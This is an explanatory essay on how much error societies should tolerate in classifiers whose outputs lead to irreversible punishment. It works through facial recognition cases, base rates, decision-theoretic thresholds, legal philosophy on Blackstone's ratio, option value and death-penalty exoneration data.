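# Error tolerance for classifiers whose outputs lead to irreversible punishment

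## How a classification becomes a punishment, and how errors are counted

A classifier is any fixed procedure, on paper or in software, that sorts people into categories from evidence about them. Examples include a checklist that gives points for tattoos, a set of criteria for entering names in a police database, and a machine-learning model that compares photographs of faces. Governments use classifiers to pick out suspected gang members, likely reoffenders, benefit cheats and wanted persons. Some of the people picked out then lose their income, their liberty, their right to stay in the country or their lives. Every classifier makes mistakes, and error tolerance concerns the number and kind of mistakes an institution may accept before it acts on the result. This question is hardest for an irreversible sanction, a penalty whose main harm nobody can undo or compensate for once the error is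 discovered.

### From evidence to sanction

Someone gathers evidence, and the classifier turns it into a score or a label. The system or an official pursues the people whose score or probability reaches a threshold. An official reviews the result, the sanction follows, and the affected person may get a chance to appeal.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, was jailed after facial recognition software, a machine-learning classifier, linked her to crimes in North Dakota. According to her legal complaint, summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), a woman used a fake ID at several banks in the West Fargo area. An investigator ran the face on the ID through the West Fargo police's software, which returned Lipps's social media photo as a potential lead. A detective in neighbouring Fargo then asked for an arrest warrant.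 Police arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she spent several months in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. She was released on Christmas Eve, after she and her attorney produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She alleges that by then she had lost her home and her car. The face match does not account for all of her time in jail, since the Tennessee detention also involved alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter.

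The mistake may have been the detectives' rather than the software's. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had submitted the surveillance photographs along with the ID. West Fargo had submitted only the ID, and Zibolski noted that a person who uses a fake ID need not be the person pictured on it. The program may therefore have done quite well at identifying the face on the card, which the detectives then took to be the face of the person who had used it. The complaint describes differences in build, facial features and tattoos between Lipps and the woman in the surveillance footage, which a reviewer comparing the two pictures could have noticed. A laboratory test of the software might have counted this search as a success, so errors need to be counted when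 someone is jailed as well as when the software produces a score.

### What an appeal can give back

Sanctions differ in how much of the harm a later correction can repair. An agency that freezes a payment by mistake can release the money with interest, but it cannot restore a tenancy that the person lost in the meantime. Months in jail are harder to repair. Release stops the harm and a court may award damages, but the person cannot get the time back. A point score on paper has helped bring about removal to a foreign prison without any hearing. Such a removal puts the person outside the custody of the court that might find the error, so their return can depend on another government. After a death, only the family can be compensated.

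Even in the middle of that range, repair can be slow and partial. Lipps is asking for $10 million. Her complaint lists anxiety and panic attacks that persist despite treatment, according to Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026). Her lawyer says the authorities dismissed the charges but never formally retracted the suspicion. Fargo has since asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

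Canada's administrative rules include a grading of this kind. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts automated systems into four impact levels. Level I decisions often have effects that are "reversible and brief"; at Level II the effects are likely reversible and short-term, at Level III difficult to reverse and ongoing, and at Level IV "irreversible and perpetual". Levels I and II allow decisions without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's deputy head, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that assigns the level, includes duration and reversibility in its scoring.

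The Canadian rules cover administrative decisions by federal bodies, not criminal sentences. They also grade decisions by type, although the same decision can be reversible for one person and irreversible for another. For example, a two-week stop in benefit payments that annoys someone with savings may lead to eviction for someone without them.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a person whom the classifier wrongly places in the category that brings the punishment. A false negative is a person who belongs in that category and whom the classifier misses. Three proportions describe how these errors turn up in practice:

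- The false positive rate is the share of people outside the category whom the classifier wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of the screened population that truly belongs in the category.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who truly belong in the category.

The false positive rate is calculated over everyone who is innocent and precision over everyone the classifier flags, and these two groups can differ enormously in size. The two measures are easy to confuse because both depend on how many innocent people are flagged.

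Suppose an authority screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are gang members, a base rate of 1 percent. The classifier correctly flags 95 percent of the members and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

| | Gang members | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 4,950 | 5,900 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 94,050 | 94,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 950 divided by 5,900, or 16 percent. About five out of six flagged people are not gang members.

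An advertisement could truthfully call this classifier "95 percent accurate", since it sorts 95,000 of the 100,000 people correctly. That figure describes how the classifier sorts people whose membership is already known. An official who sees a flag has to infer membership from it, and may well misread the figure as a 95 percent chance that the flagged person is a gang member. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide because a rule that never flagged anybody would be right about 99,000 people, making it 99 percent accurate, but would find no gang members.

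The same classifier's precision depends on the population the authority applies it to. On a prison wing where half the inmates are members, 95 percent of its flags are right. In a city where one resident in 1,000 is a member, it flags 95 members and 4,995 non-members for every 100,000 residents, a precision below 2 percent. To reach 90 percent precision in the original population while still catching 950 members, the authority could allow only about 106 false positives, so the false positive rate would have to drop from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

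The US National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), did a similar calculation for lie detector tests, in which an examiner classifies people from charts of their heart rate and other bodily responses. It considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a more accurate test than the research supported. With the threshold set to catch most of the spies, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail. With a higher threshold for failing, only 39 loyal employees fail and over 99.5 percent of the staff are classified correctly, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. Passing everyone without a test would be 99.9 percent accurate. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, and where to set it depends on how much worse a false positive is than a false negative.

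British police have had to make that choice with software. Forces search the Police National Database with a machine-learning program that compares a suspect's picture with custody photographs and returns the closest faces. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of that program on 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the set. At a threshold of 0.9, the program produced no false positives but found the right person in only 91.9 percent of such searches. That is a fairly small loss in exchange for no false positives, though the volunteers' photographs were generally good and police often have to work with worse ones.

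*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a possible match in 2024 after a review found bias against women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. Those two percentages don't show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person.

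A classifier can be precise even when the base rate is low. London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition, in which street cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true. That is a precision of 99.5 percent, even though far fewer than one face in a hundred set off an alert. Precision was this high because the false positive rate was only 0.0003 percent of faces scanned, thousands of times lower than in the gang example.

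A true alert means only that the person was on the watchlist, which includes people whom officers just want to check for breaches of court conditions; the 2,067 true alerts led to 962 arrests. The false-match rate per face scanned, which police forces like to publish, does not determine precision. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That rate is lower than the Metropolitan Police's, but precision was zero if the false match was the only alert, and 99 percent if there were also 99 correct alerts.

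Some classifiers give a probability instead of a yes or no, and these should be checked for calibration, which means that about 90 percent of the cases given a probability of 90 percent turn out to be true. In the gang example, a calibrated system would give the people it flagged an average probability of 16 percent. Many scores are not probabilities. The London cameras raise an alert at a similarity score of 0.6, which could be mistaken for a 60 percent chance of being right, but almost all the alerts were correct. A calibrated classifier can also be uninformative. One that gave each of the 100,000 people a 1 percent chance of membership would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell any of them apart.

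### How often, how bad, and for whom

Debates about classifiers tend to conflate how often the system errs, how much harm each error does, and who bears that harm. The London cameras produced few false alerts, 10 in more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. A later Metropolitan Police statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, gave a figure of 12 for "last year". Such counts are fairly trustworthy because an officer who stops the wrong person usually learns of it within minutes.

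Errors in database searches come to light much more slowly, if at all. Wilding and Boffey note that police chiefs' documents from November 2025 recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. The lack of reports means little unless someone was looking for such arrests. In January 2026 the police wrongly arrested an Asian man, and POST reports that the technology was implicated. Two months later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the Home Secretary (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026) to ask how the Home Office tracks arrests that rest on a mistaken match, and how many there had been.

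The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. Other mistaken stops have gone worse. Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras misidentified in February 2024, says that police detained him for 30 minutes. What happened to Lipps was far worse still, and no error rate captures that difference. The 4,950 false positives in the gang example are a tolerable nuisance if a flag only leads an officer to reread a file, but they are 4,950 wrongful deportations if each flag leads to deportation.

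The National Research Council concluded that if agencies used polygraphs for screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and never be a basis for personnel action. Otherwise, managers might have to "stall or sacrifice the careers" of many loyal employees for a better chance of catching one spy. The council noted that doctors also screen with imperfect tests but can usually follow up with a more accurate one, whereas no such test exists for polygraph screening.

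An average error rate can also hide how unevenly errors are distributed. Suppose 10,000 of the 99,000 non-members in the gang example live in one neighbourhood and account for 3,000 of the 4,950 false positives. The overall false positive rate is still 5 percent, but it is 30 percent for non-members in that neighbourhood and about 2 percent for those elsewhere.

Eight of the ten people whom the London cameras wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, which is fair, but ten cases also cannot show that the system treats groups equally. The National Physical Laboratory used far more searches to test the database software, which is a different program. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the reference set returned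 a false match 0.04 percent of the time for White subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. The figure for Black subjects is an average of two very different rates, 0.4 percent for men and 9.9 percent for women. A false match harms someone whose picture was already in the database and who may not know that a search took place. The laboratory added that it does no direct harm to the unknown person in the search photograph.

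## How the cost of each error sets the threshold

An authority is rarely certain that someone is guilty, so it has to decide how probable guilt must be before it punishes. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, derives that probability from the harm each kind of mistake does. The algebra is short, and most of the disagreement is about which harms to count and who should count them.

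### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an official thinks a person is guilty with probability *p* and must either punish or release them. Let C_FP, the cost of a false positive, be how much worse it is to punish an innocent person than to release them. Let C_FN, the cost of a false negative, be how much worse it is to release a guilty person than to punish them.

If the official punishes, the person is innocent with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected added cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If the official releases, the expected added cost is *p* × C_FN. Punishing is the less costly choice when

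(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, since multiplying both by the same number leaves the fraction unchanged. If the two errors are equally bad, the official should punish when guilt is more likely than not. If a false positive is 10 times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.909, and if it is 100 times as bad, 100/101, or 0.990.

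*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version for machine-learning classifiers, in which each combination of decision and truth has its own cost. Let PI be the cost of punishing an innocent person, RI the cost of releasing one, RG the cost of releasing a guilty person and PG the cost of punishing one. The threshold is then (PI − RI) / ((PI − RI) + (RG − PG)), where PI − RI is C_FP and RG − PG is C_FN.

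Elkan insists on measuring all four costs from the same baseline, such as the situation just before the decision. The harm a crime has already done remains whether or not the offender goes to prison, so it adds equally to RG and PG and cancels out. C_FN therefore covers only the future harm that punishment would have prevented, plus whatever value there is in giving guilty people what they deserve.

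Each error must also have a higher cost than the correct decision. If an agency sees no harm in penalising innocent people, its C_FP is zero and so is its threshold. It would then penalise everyone and have no need for a classifier.

A very low threshold can be sensible when a false positive does little harm. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank loses $20 in goodwill if it refuses a legitimate card payment and gains $20 if it refuses a fraudulent one. If it approves the payment, it earns 2 percent on a legitimate purchase and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one. For a $1,000 purchase, C_FP is $40 and C_FN is $1,020, so the bank should refuse once the probability of fraud passes about 4 percent. The same fraud score could easily be used both to refuse a payment and to send someone to prison, but nobody should go to prison on a 4 percent probability of fraud.

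### The same rule in odds

The rule is equivalent to punishing only if the odds of guilt, *p* / (1 − *p*), exceed the cost ratio. With a cost ratio of 10, the odds must be better than 10 to 1.

Odds also make it easier to see how strong the evidence must be. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of guilt after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the evidence's likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times as often the evidence appears among guilty people as among innocent people. Kaplow (2024) traces tests based on this ratio to the statisticians Neyman and Pearson in 1933 and says such tests are much more familiar in medicine than in law.

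In the gang screening described earlier, there are 99 non-members for every member. To reach odds of 10 to 1 in favour of membership, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 10 × 99, or 990. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19, which is too weak by a factor of about 52.

| Cost ratio | Threshold probability | Likelihood ratio needed at a 1 percent base rate | Likelihood ratio needed at a 50 percent base rate |
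|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 99 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 990 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 9,900 | 100 |

On the prison wing, where the base rate is 50 percent, the same flag meets the threshold at a cost ratio of 10 but not at 100. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, provided that the evidence has the same distribution within each group in both places.

In the general population, acting on the flag would do more harm than having no classifier. If a missed member counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful punishment as ten, punishing everyone flagged causes 49,550 units of harm, from 4,950 false positives and 50 false negatives, while punishing nobody causes 1,000. The flags would be worth acting on only if a wrongful punishment were less than a fifth as bad as a missed member.

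More evidence can close the gap. Three unrelated pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 19, have a combined ratio of 6,859, which is more than enough. But multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces are independent among the guilty and among the innocent, and often they are not. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, gives the example of a robbery that took fifteen minutes, some time between 3:00 and 3:30 a.m. One witness saw the accused half a mile away at 3:10, and another saw the accused there at 3:20. Each sighting looks suspicious on its own, but together they are an alibi, because they leave no fifteen-minute gap in which the accused could have committed the robbery.

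The starting odds matter just as much. Tribe considers evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If the accused starts with an even chance of guilt, the evidence raises that chance above 99.9 percent. If jurors instead treat the accused as someone picked at random from 200 million Americans, the same evidence raises the chance to only about one in 200,000.

Courts don't try people picked at random. Laudan (2013), a philosopher of science and law, writes in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior* that roughly 80 percent of trials end in conviction, so most defendants are presumably guilty. He would have jurors start by acknowledging that they have seen no proof yet, rather than by assigning a tiny probability of guilt. A mass screening is closer to Tribe's random draw, since no detective or prosecutor has narrowed down who gets screened.

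The rule also works only if *p* is calibrated. Elkan warns that naive Bayesian classifiers tend to give estimates too close to 0 or 1, and advises finding a working threshold by experiment. Some predictions are also unstable. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models on different samples of the same data about reoffending. For nearly a quarter of the people in the test set, the models split almost evenly, so the outcome depended on which sample was used to train the model. They propose a system that declines to classify such people. That seems right where a wrong answer means prison, because changing the threshold can't make an arbitrary prediction reliable.

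### Blackstone's ten guilty persons

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 0.909. *Machine Learning and Deterrence* (Chen and Sigstad, 2022) uses Blackstone's ratio this way.

The number of errors of each kind depends on how many defendants are guilty and on how well the evidence separates them from the rest. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that a court that convicts above 91 percent therefore will not necessarily free ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, although many readers also take the maxim as a forecast of that ratio.

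Suppose two courts each try 1,000 people and convict whenever the probability of guilt exceeds 90.9 percent. In Court A, 900 defendants are 95 percent likely to be guilty and the other 100 are 20 percent likely. In Court B, 500 are 95 percent likely to be guilty and the other 500 are 80 percent likely.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 900 | 500 |
| Acquitted | 100 | 500 |
| Innocent people convicted | 45 | 25 |
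| Guilty people acquitted | 20 | 400 |

Courts A and B both apply the ten-to-one valuation correctly, yet Court A convicts more than two innocent people for each guilty person it frees, while Court B frees 16 guilty people for each innocent person it convicts.

Forcing the counts to match the maxim would make things worse. Court A would have to acquit about 297 of the people with strong evidence against them. It would then convict about 30 innocent people and free about 302 guilty ones, raising its total cost from 470 to about 604 when a wrongful conviction counts as ten wrongful acquittals. Court B would have to convict about 54 people despite a one-in-five chance that each was innocent. DeKay concludes that probability thresholds are sound and that the mistake is wanting a particular ratio of errors. By the same reasoning, an agency cannot show that its threshold is fair by reporting that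 it misses ten offenders for every person it wrongly punishes.

### Kaplan's jurors and Tribe's objections

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to criminal trials in a 1968 article, *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*. He wrote the threshold above as 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Di is the disutility of convicting an innocent person and Dg is the disutility of acquitting a guilty one. In his view, proof beyond reasonable doubt is a high threshold because people think wrongful convictions are much worse than wrongful acquittals.

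According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, Kaplan thought judges give jurors no numerical threshold for conviction because a figure such as 0.995 would sound like permission to convict one innocent person in 200. He also thought the right figure varies with the crime and even with the defendant.

Kaplan's formula sets the threshold for conviction by how bad each error would be, so it can justify convicting someone who is probably innocent. In *The Uncertainty of Proof*, Ligertwood describes an unemployed man with a bad record who is accused of one burglary during a spate of them. Jurors might think that freeing a serial burglar would be a disaster and that jailing this man by mistake would be no great loss. If they judged the wrongful acquittal four times as bad, the formula would have them convict at a probability of 20 percent.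 Ligertwood answers that criminal law has never let juries reason this way, and that they must decide only whether the prosecution has proved the facts.

Kaplan did not want jurors to hear about a defendant's earlier convictions, because they might then care less about convicting that person wrongly. Tribe used this against Kaplan's model, arguing that if all that mattered were how good or bad each of the four outcomes is, there would be nothing wrong with jurors reasoning that way. The model leaves out the reasons for hiding a record, such as giving everyone a fair chance to answer a precise charge.

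Tribe's wider objection is that people care how an outcome comes about. The lynching of an innocent man is worse than his mistaken conviction after a fair trial, though both punish the innocent. It may also be worse to convict someone wrongly on a probability just above the threshold than on evidence that seemed overwhelming. The costs would then depend on *p*, and Tribe suggested that there might be no single threshold. DeKay checked the algebra for costs that change linearly with *p* and found that exactly one threshold remains. It is the original threshold if the probability of guilt affects both costs equally. This answers the technical objection but doesn't address the point about lynching, and an agency that punishes without a hearing ought to count the lack of one as part of the harm.

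Tribe also objected to Kaplan's leaving the calculation to jurors. A juror who hopes that the accused is guilty may let that hope bias how they weigh both the evidence and the costs, and different juries would treat similar defendants differently. Tribe thought lawmakers should set the standard in advance instead. Classifiers usually work this way already, since someone sets the threshold before any particular case comes up.

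But the people who set the cost ratio have interests too. Tribe noted that the constituents who matter most to a rulemaker may be the least likely to face a false accusation. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) similarly argues that agencies and companies that use algorithms may put their own benefit ahead of the public's. A benefits office that saves money on every wrongly stopped payment, for example, has a reason to treat C_FP as small. The paper proposes that lopsided errors should create a rebuttable presumption in favour of disclosure. The agency needs the chance to rebut it because a justified cost ratio of 10 or 100 can also produce lopsided errors.

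A rulemaker needs facts that Kaplan's formula leaves out, such as how many innocent people come to trial and how a threshold affects crime. Tribe sketched an alternative in which the rulemaker chooses among achievable combinations of conviction rates for the guilty and the innocent. In his example, a rulemaker would let the conviction rate for the innocent rise from 1 to 1.5 percent in order to raise the rate for the guilty from 60 to 65 percent.

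Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the base rate. In a court where 800 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, it results in the conviction of 40 more guilty people and one more innocent person. In the gang screening, it would result in 50 more members being caught and 495 more people being wrongly punished. A rulemaker who looks only at percentages could approve both without noticing this difference.

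Tribe's best-known objection is to stating the threshold as a number at all. He saw a great difference between a system that sometimes errs although every jury tries to be certain and one that tells juries to aim for a 1 percent error rate. In his view, a public that convicts someone despite a measured doubt tells that person it would rather risk injustice than look for better proof. This objection is serious for juries but weaker against software, where the threshold exists as a number whether or not anyone announces it. Tribe conceded that if the courts really did punish despite measured doubt, candour about it might be very valuable because it could create pressure for reform.

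### The victims of wrongful acquittals

Laudan argued that admirers of Blackstone's maxim underrate the harm of letting guilty people go free. A violent offender who goes free may attack someone else, and that victim is as innocent as a wrongly convicted defendant.

The number of crimes that imprisonment prevents can have a large effect on the threshold. Suppose a wrongful prison sentence is as bad as ten serious assaults. If imprisoning a guilty defendant prevents one such assault on average, the cost ratio is 10 and the threshold is 0.909. If it prevents five, the cost ratio falls to 2 and the threshold to 0.667.

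It is hard to establish how many guilty people go free. *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent* (Laudan, 2015) starts from the 232,000 people arrested for violent crimes in the United States in 2008 but not convicted. Only about 15,000 of them were acquitted at trial. The rest left the system earlier, so a lower threshold for juries would not have directly changed their cases, though prosecutors might drop fewer cases if convictions were easier to get.

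Convicting the wrong person can also endanger future victims, because the police stop looking for the real offender. That harm belongs in C_FP, at least to the extent that the police would otherwise have caught the offender. No one has good figures for comparing the costs of the two errors. In *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law* (2024), Hazel cites several estimates of the cost of wrongful convictions but knows of no study that focuses on the cost of wrongly letting people off.

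Laudan is right that a cost ratio of 10 has no special authority and that future victims count, but his argument is about violent crime. It gives much less support to a low threshold for benefit overpayments, where a missed case mostly costs money, or for gang labels, where the person may have hurt nobody. An agency that cites future victims should be able to say how many its penalty would protect.

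### When people respond to the threshold

So far the number of guilty people has been fixed, but a threshold can change how people behave, partly through deterrence. Someone deciding whether to break the law compares the gain with the expected extra punishment, which is the penalty multiplied by the difference between the chance of being punished if guilty and if innocent. For the gang classifier, that difference is 90 percentage points. False positives therefore weaken deterrence, because people who may be punished anyway have less reason to obey the law.

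Wrongful punishments can also frighten people away from lawful behaviour. For instance, a claimant may give up a benefit for fear of being accused of fraud. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the optimal evidence threshold balances deterrence against this chilling effect and depends on almost none of the factors behind the traditional legal standards.

Chen and Sigstad imagine a machine-learning system that perfectly estimates every defendant's probability of guilt, using both evidence of the act and fixed characteristics such as gender or social status. They show that punishing everyone above a threshold probability would then give the best possible trade-off between the two kinds of error, but could also destroy the incentive to obey the law.

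The odds rule explains why. With a cost ratio of 10, if one person in 1,000 in a group offends, the system can punish a member only on evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 9,990, so members can offend with little to fear. If 95 percent of a group offends, the required ratio is about 0.53. The system would then punish members even on evidence almost twice as common among the innocent as among the guilty, so they would gain little by staying honest. In the extreme case, where a person's characteristics fully reveal how much they stand to gain from crime, everyone in the model ends up offending.

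Chen and Sigstad propose ignoring the base rate and the fixed characteristics, and punishing when the evidence of the act is strong enough by itself. This has some appeal because people would answer for what they did rather than for the group they belong to. But someone has to separate the evidence from the characteristics, which Chen and Sigstad say an algorithm cannot do unaided. The 2022 draft also has only theoretical results, which assume that guilt leaves the same traces in every group. Its planned test on Brazilian labour lawsuits had not yet produced results.

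Rewarding accuracy can favour a rule that discourages compliance, as a worked example in Penn's *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025) shows. A rule that rewards people who appear to comply leads 81 percent to comply and classifies 78.7 percent of people correctly. A rule that rewards people who appear not to comply leads only 13 percent to comply, but classifies 80.1 percent correctly. The second rule is more accurate because it leads more people to behave the same way, which makes them easier to predict.

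### Whether a cost can capture the wrong

A rule designed for deterrence can require punishing people who are probably innocent. In the group where one person in 1,000 offends, if the authority punishes on any evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 or more, someone who just meets that standard has about a 9 percent chance of being guilty. If the threat worked so well that almost nobody offended, nearly everyone punished would be innocent, unless the evidence were perfect. Tribe also warned that if deterrence depended simply on the number of convictions, a rulemaker might convict more innocent people on purpose. He thought this might be a decisive objection to such an analysis.

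The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues in *Principle, Policy, Procedure* that the calculation misses a moral harm that only unjust punishment inflicts, separate from ordinary harms such as pain and lost years. A guilty prisoner and an innocent one may suffer equally, but the innocent one also suffers an injustice, even if nobody ever finds out. On this view, people have a right not to be convicted of crimes they did not commit.

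One way to honour such a right would be to make C_FP infinite. The threshold would then be certainty, which evidence never provides, so the state could punish nobody. Dworkin accepts that people are not entitled to the most accurate trials possible, however expensive. He also rejects the view that officials may set procedures purely by the balance of public benefit, leaving the accused with no claim to any particular level of accuracy. He argues that people are entitled to procedures that give the moral harm its proper weight, and to consistent weighting across procedures.

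The formula can accommodate much of this, since an authority can add the moral harm to C_FP, which raises the threshold. A positive C_FP also rules out punishing someone known to be innocent, because at *p* = 0 punishment has a cost and release has none. But if officials subtract public benefits, such as the deterrent value of a scapegoat, from the cost of punishing an innocent person, large enough benefits make C_FP negative. The formula then recommends punishing people whom everyone knows to be innocent. Dworkin's right limits what may go into the sum, so that no gain to other people can make a wrongful punishment count as a good result.

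The demand for consistency is harder to express as a cost because it concerns how one person's risk compares with another's. A government might require near certainty before dismissing one of its own officials for gang membership, yet deport foreigners on a flag that is right one time in six. Even if the total cost of these rules were low, the foreigners could fairly object that the government gave the same injustice less weight when it happened to them.

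## What changes when the punishment cannot be undone

The threshold formula covers only two choices, punishing or releasing. Often an official can also hold the case until better evidence arrives. Besides making a false positive more harmful, irreversibility means that evidence arriving after the punishment comes too late to help the person punished.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a flagged person is guilty with probability 0.95. If the loss is 10 for punishing an innocent person and 1 for releasing a guilty one, the threshold is 0.909, so punishment is the better choice under the formula. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, for punishing now and 0.95 for releasing.

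Now suppose the official can postpone the decision until a hearing that always reaches the right answer, and that the hearing and the delay together carry a loss of 0.1. The official then makes no mistakes, so the total loss is 0.1. Punishing at once would carry five times that loss, even though 0.95 is above the threshold.

Suppose instead that a sanction does the same harm of 10 to an innocent person if it is never overturned, but a successful appeal can undo most of that harm. If every innocent person appeals and wins, and the remaining harm is 1, including the trouble of appealing, then punishing at once gives a loss of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. This is half the loss from holding everyone's hearing first, so the authority should punish at once and correct its mistakes afterwards.

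Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, published the general result in 1974, in work on environmental preservation. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it for a tract of land that someone can develop or preserve in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and nobody will know until the second period starts whether development or preservation is worth more in that period. Preserving the land in the first period keeps both options available when the answer is known.

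Let *D* and *P* be the second-period benefits of development and preservation. Someone who ignores future information picks whichever looks better on average and expects max(E[*D*], E[*P*]), where E means the average over possible outcomes. Someone who waits picks whichever turns out better and expects E[max(*D*, *P*)]. The second amount is never smaller than the first, because choosing the best option in each case is at least as good as making one choice for all cases. The difference is the option value, and it exists even for people who don't mind risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used the averages anyway.

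In the punishment example, the choice that is best on average has an expected loss of 0.5, and making the right choice in every case has a loss of zero, so the option value is 0.5. A perfect hearing is worth holding if it adds less than 0.5 to the loss.

Developing the land early may still be better than waiting, because the benefits may be larger than the option value. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also points out that the argument for waiting requires an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. An agency that sets aside a flagged person's file for six months without investigating further has the disadvantages of delay but gains no information.

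### How good the hearing has to be

Real hearings make mistakes. If a hearing condemns a share *a* of the innocent people who come before it and clears a share *b* of the guilty, the expected cost of holding the case is

hearing cost + (1 − *p*) × *a* × 10 + *p* × *b* × 1

where *p* is again the probability of guilt before the hearing. For the irreversible sanction, punishing at once still costs 0.5 when *p* is 0.95.

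| Hearing | Hearing cost | Cost of holding at *p* = 0.95 | Best choice at *p* = 0.95 | Range of *p* where holding is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.1 | 0.10 | Hold | 0.10 to 0.99 |
| Wrong 10 percent of the time | 0.1 | 0.245 | Hold | 0.58 to 0.98 |
| Wrong 30 percent of the time | 0.1 | 0.535 | Punish | 0.84 to 0.945 |
| Always right | 0.6 | 0.60 | Punish | 0.60 to 0.94 |
| Upholds every flag | 0.1 | 0.60 | Punish | Never |

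When a hearing is perfectly accurate and cheap, two thresholds replace the single threshold of 0.909. The official should release people below 0.10, punish immediately only those above 0.99, and hold everyone in between. A less accurate or more expensive hearing narrows that middle range.

The hearing doesn't have to be very accurate. If holding it adds a loss of 0.1, it is worthwhile when it is right more than about 72 percent of the time, because the alternative is to punish all of the innocent. If it never frees a guilty person, it needs to clear only slightly more than one in five innocent people.

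A hearing that upholds every flag is worse than no hearing, because it punishes the same people and adds cost and delay. A reviewer who rereads the file that produced the flag may uphold nearly every one. The 0.95 probability already reflects what is in that file, so the reviewer needs evidence from outside it, such as the bank records that cleared Angela Lipps.

### How late errors come to light

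The case for punishing first depended on every innocent person winning an appeal. If only half of them do, the expected loss from punishing at once rises from 0.05 to 0.275, above the 0.1 for a perfect hearing beforehand. Punishing first is the better policy only if more than about 89 percent of the innocent win their appeals.

In *Different Arguments*, Friedman disputes the argument that the death penalty should be abolished because it cannot be undone. He says courts seldom discover their mistakes, and a wrongful imprisonment that nobody recognises is as irreversible as a wrongful execution.

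Death sentences provide unusually good evidence on error rates because lawyers and courts keep re-examining these cases for years. Juries and judges impose the sentences, rather than point scores or software. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) studied the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004. By the end of 2004, 943 of them had been executed and 117, or 1.6 percent, had been exonerated.

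That 1.6 percent understates the errors. Many of the prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two, and over a third had been resentenced to a lesser punishment, usually life in prison, after which lawyers and courts gave them far less attention. Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. They measured time to exoneration, as a medical study might measure time to death from a disease, and treated prisoners who died or left death row for other reasons as having left the study. They estimated that 4.1 percent would have been exonerated within 21.4 years if everyone had stayed under threat of execution (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 5.2 percent).

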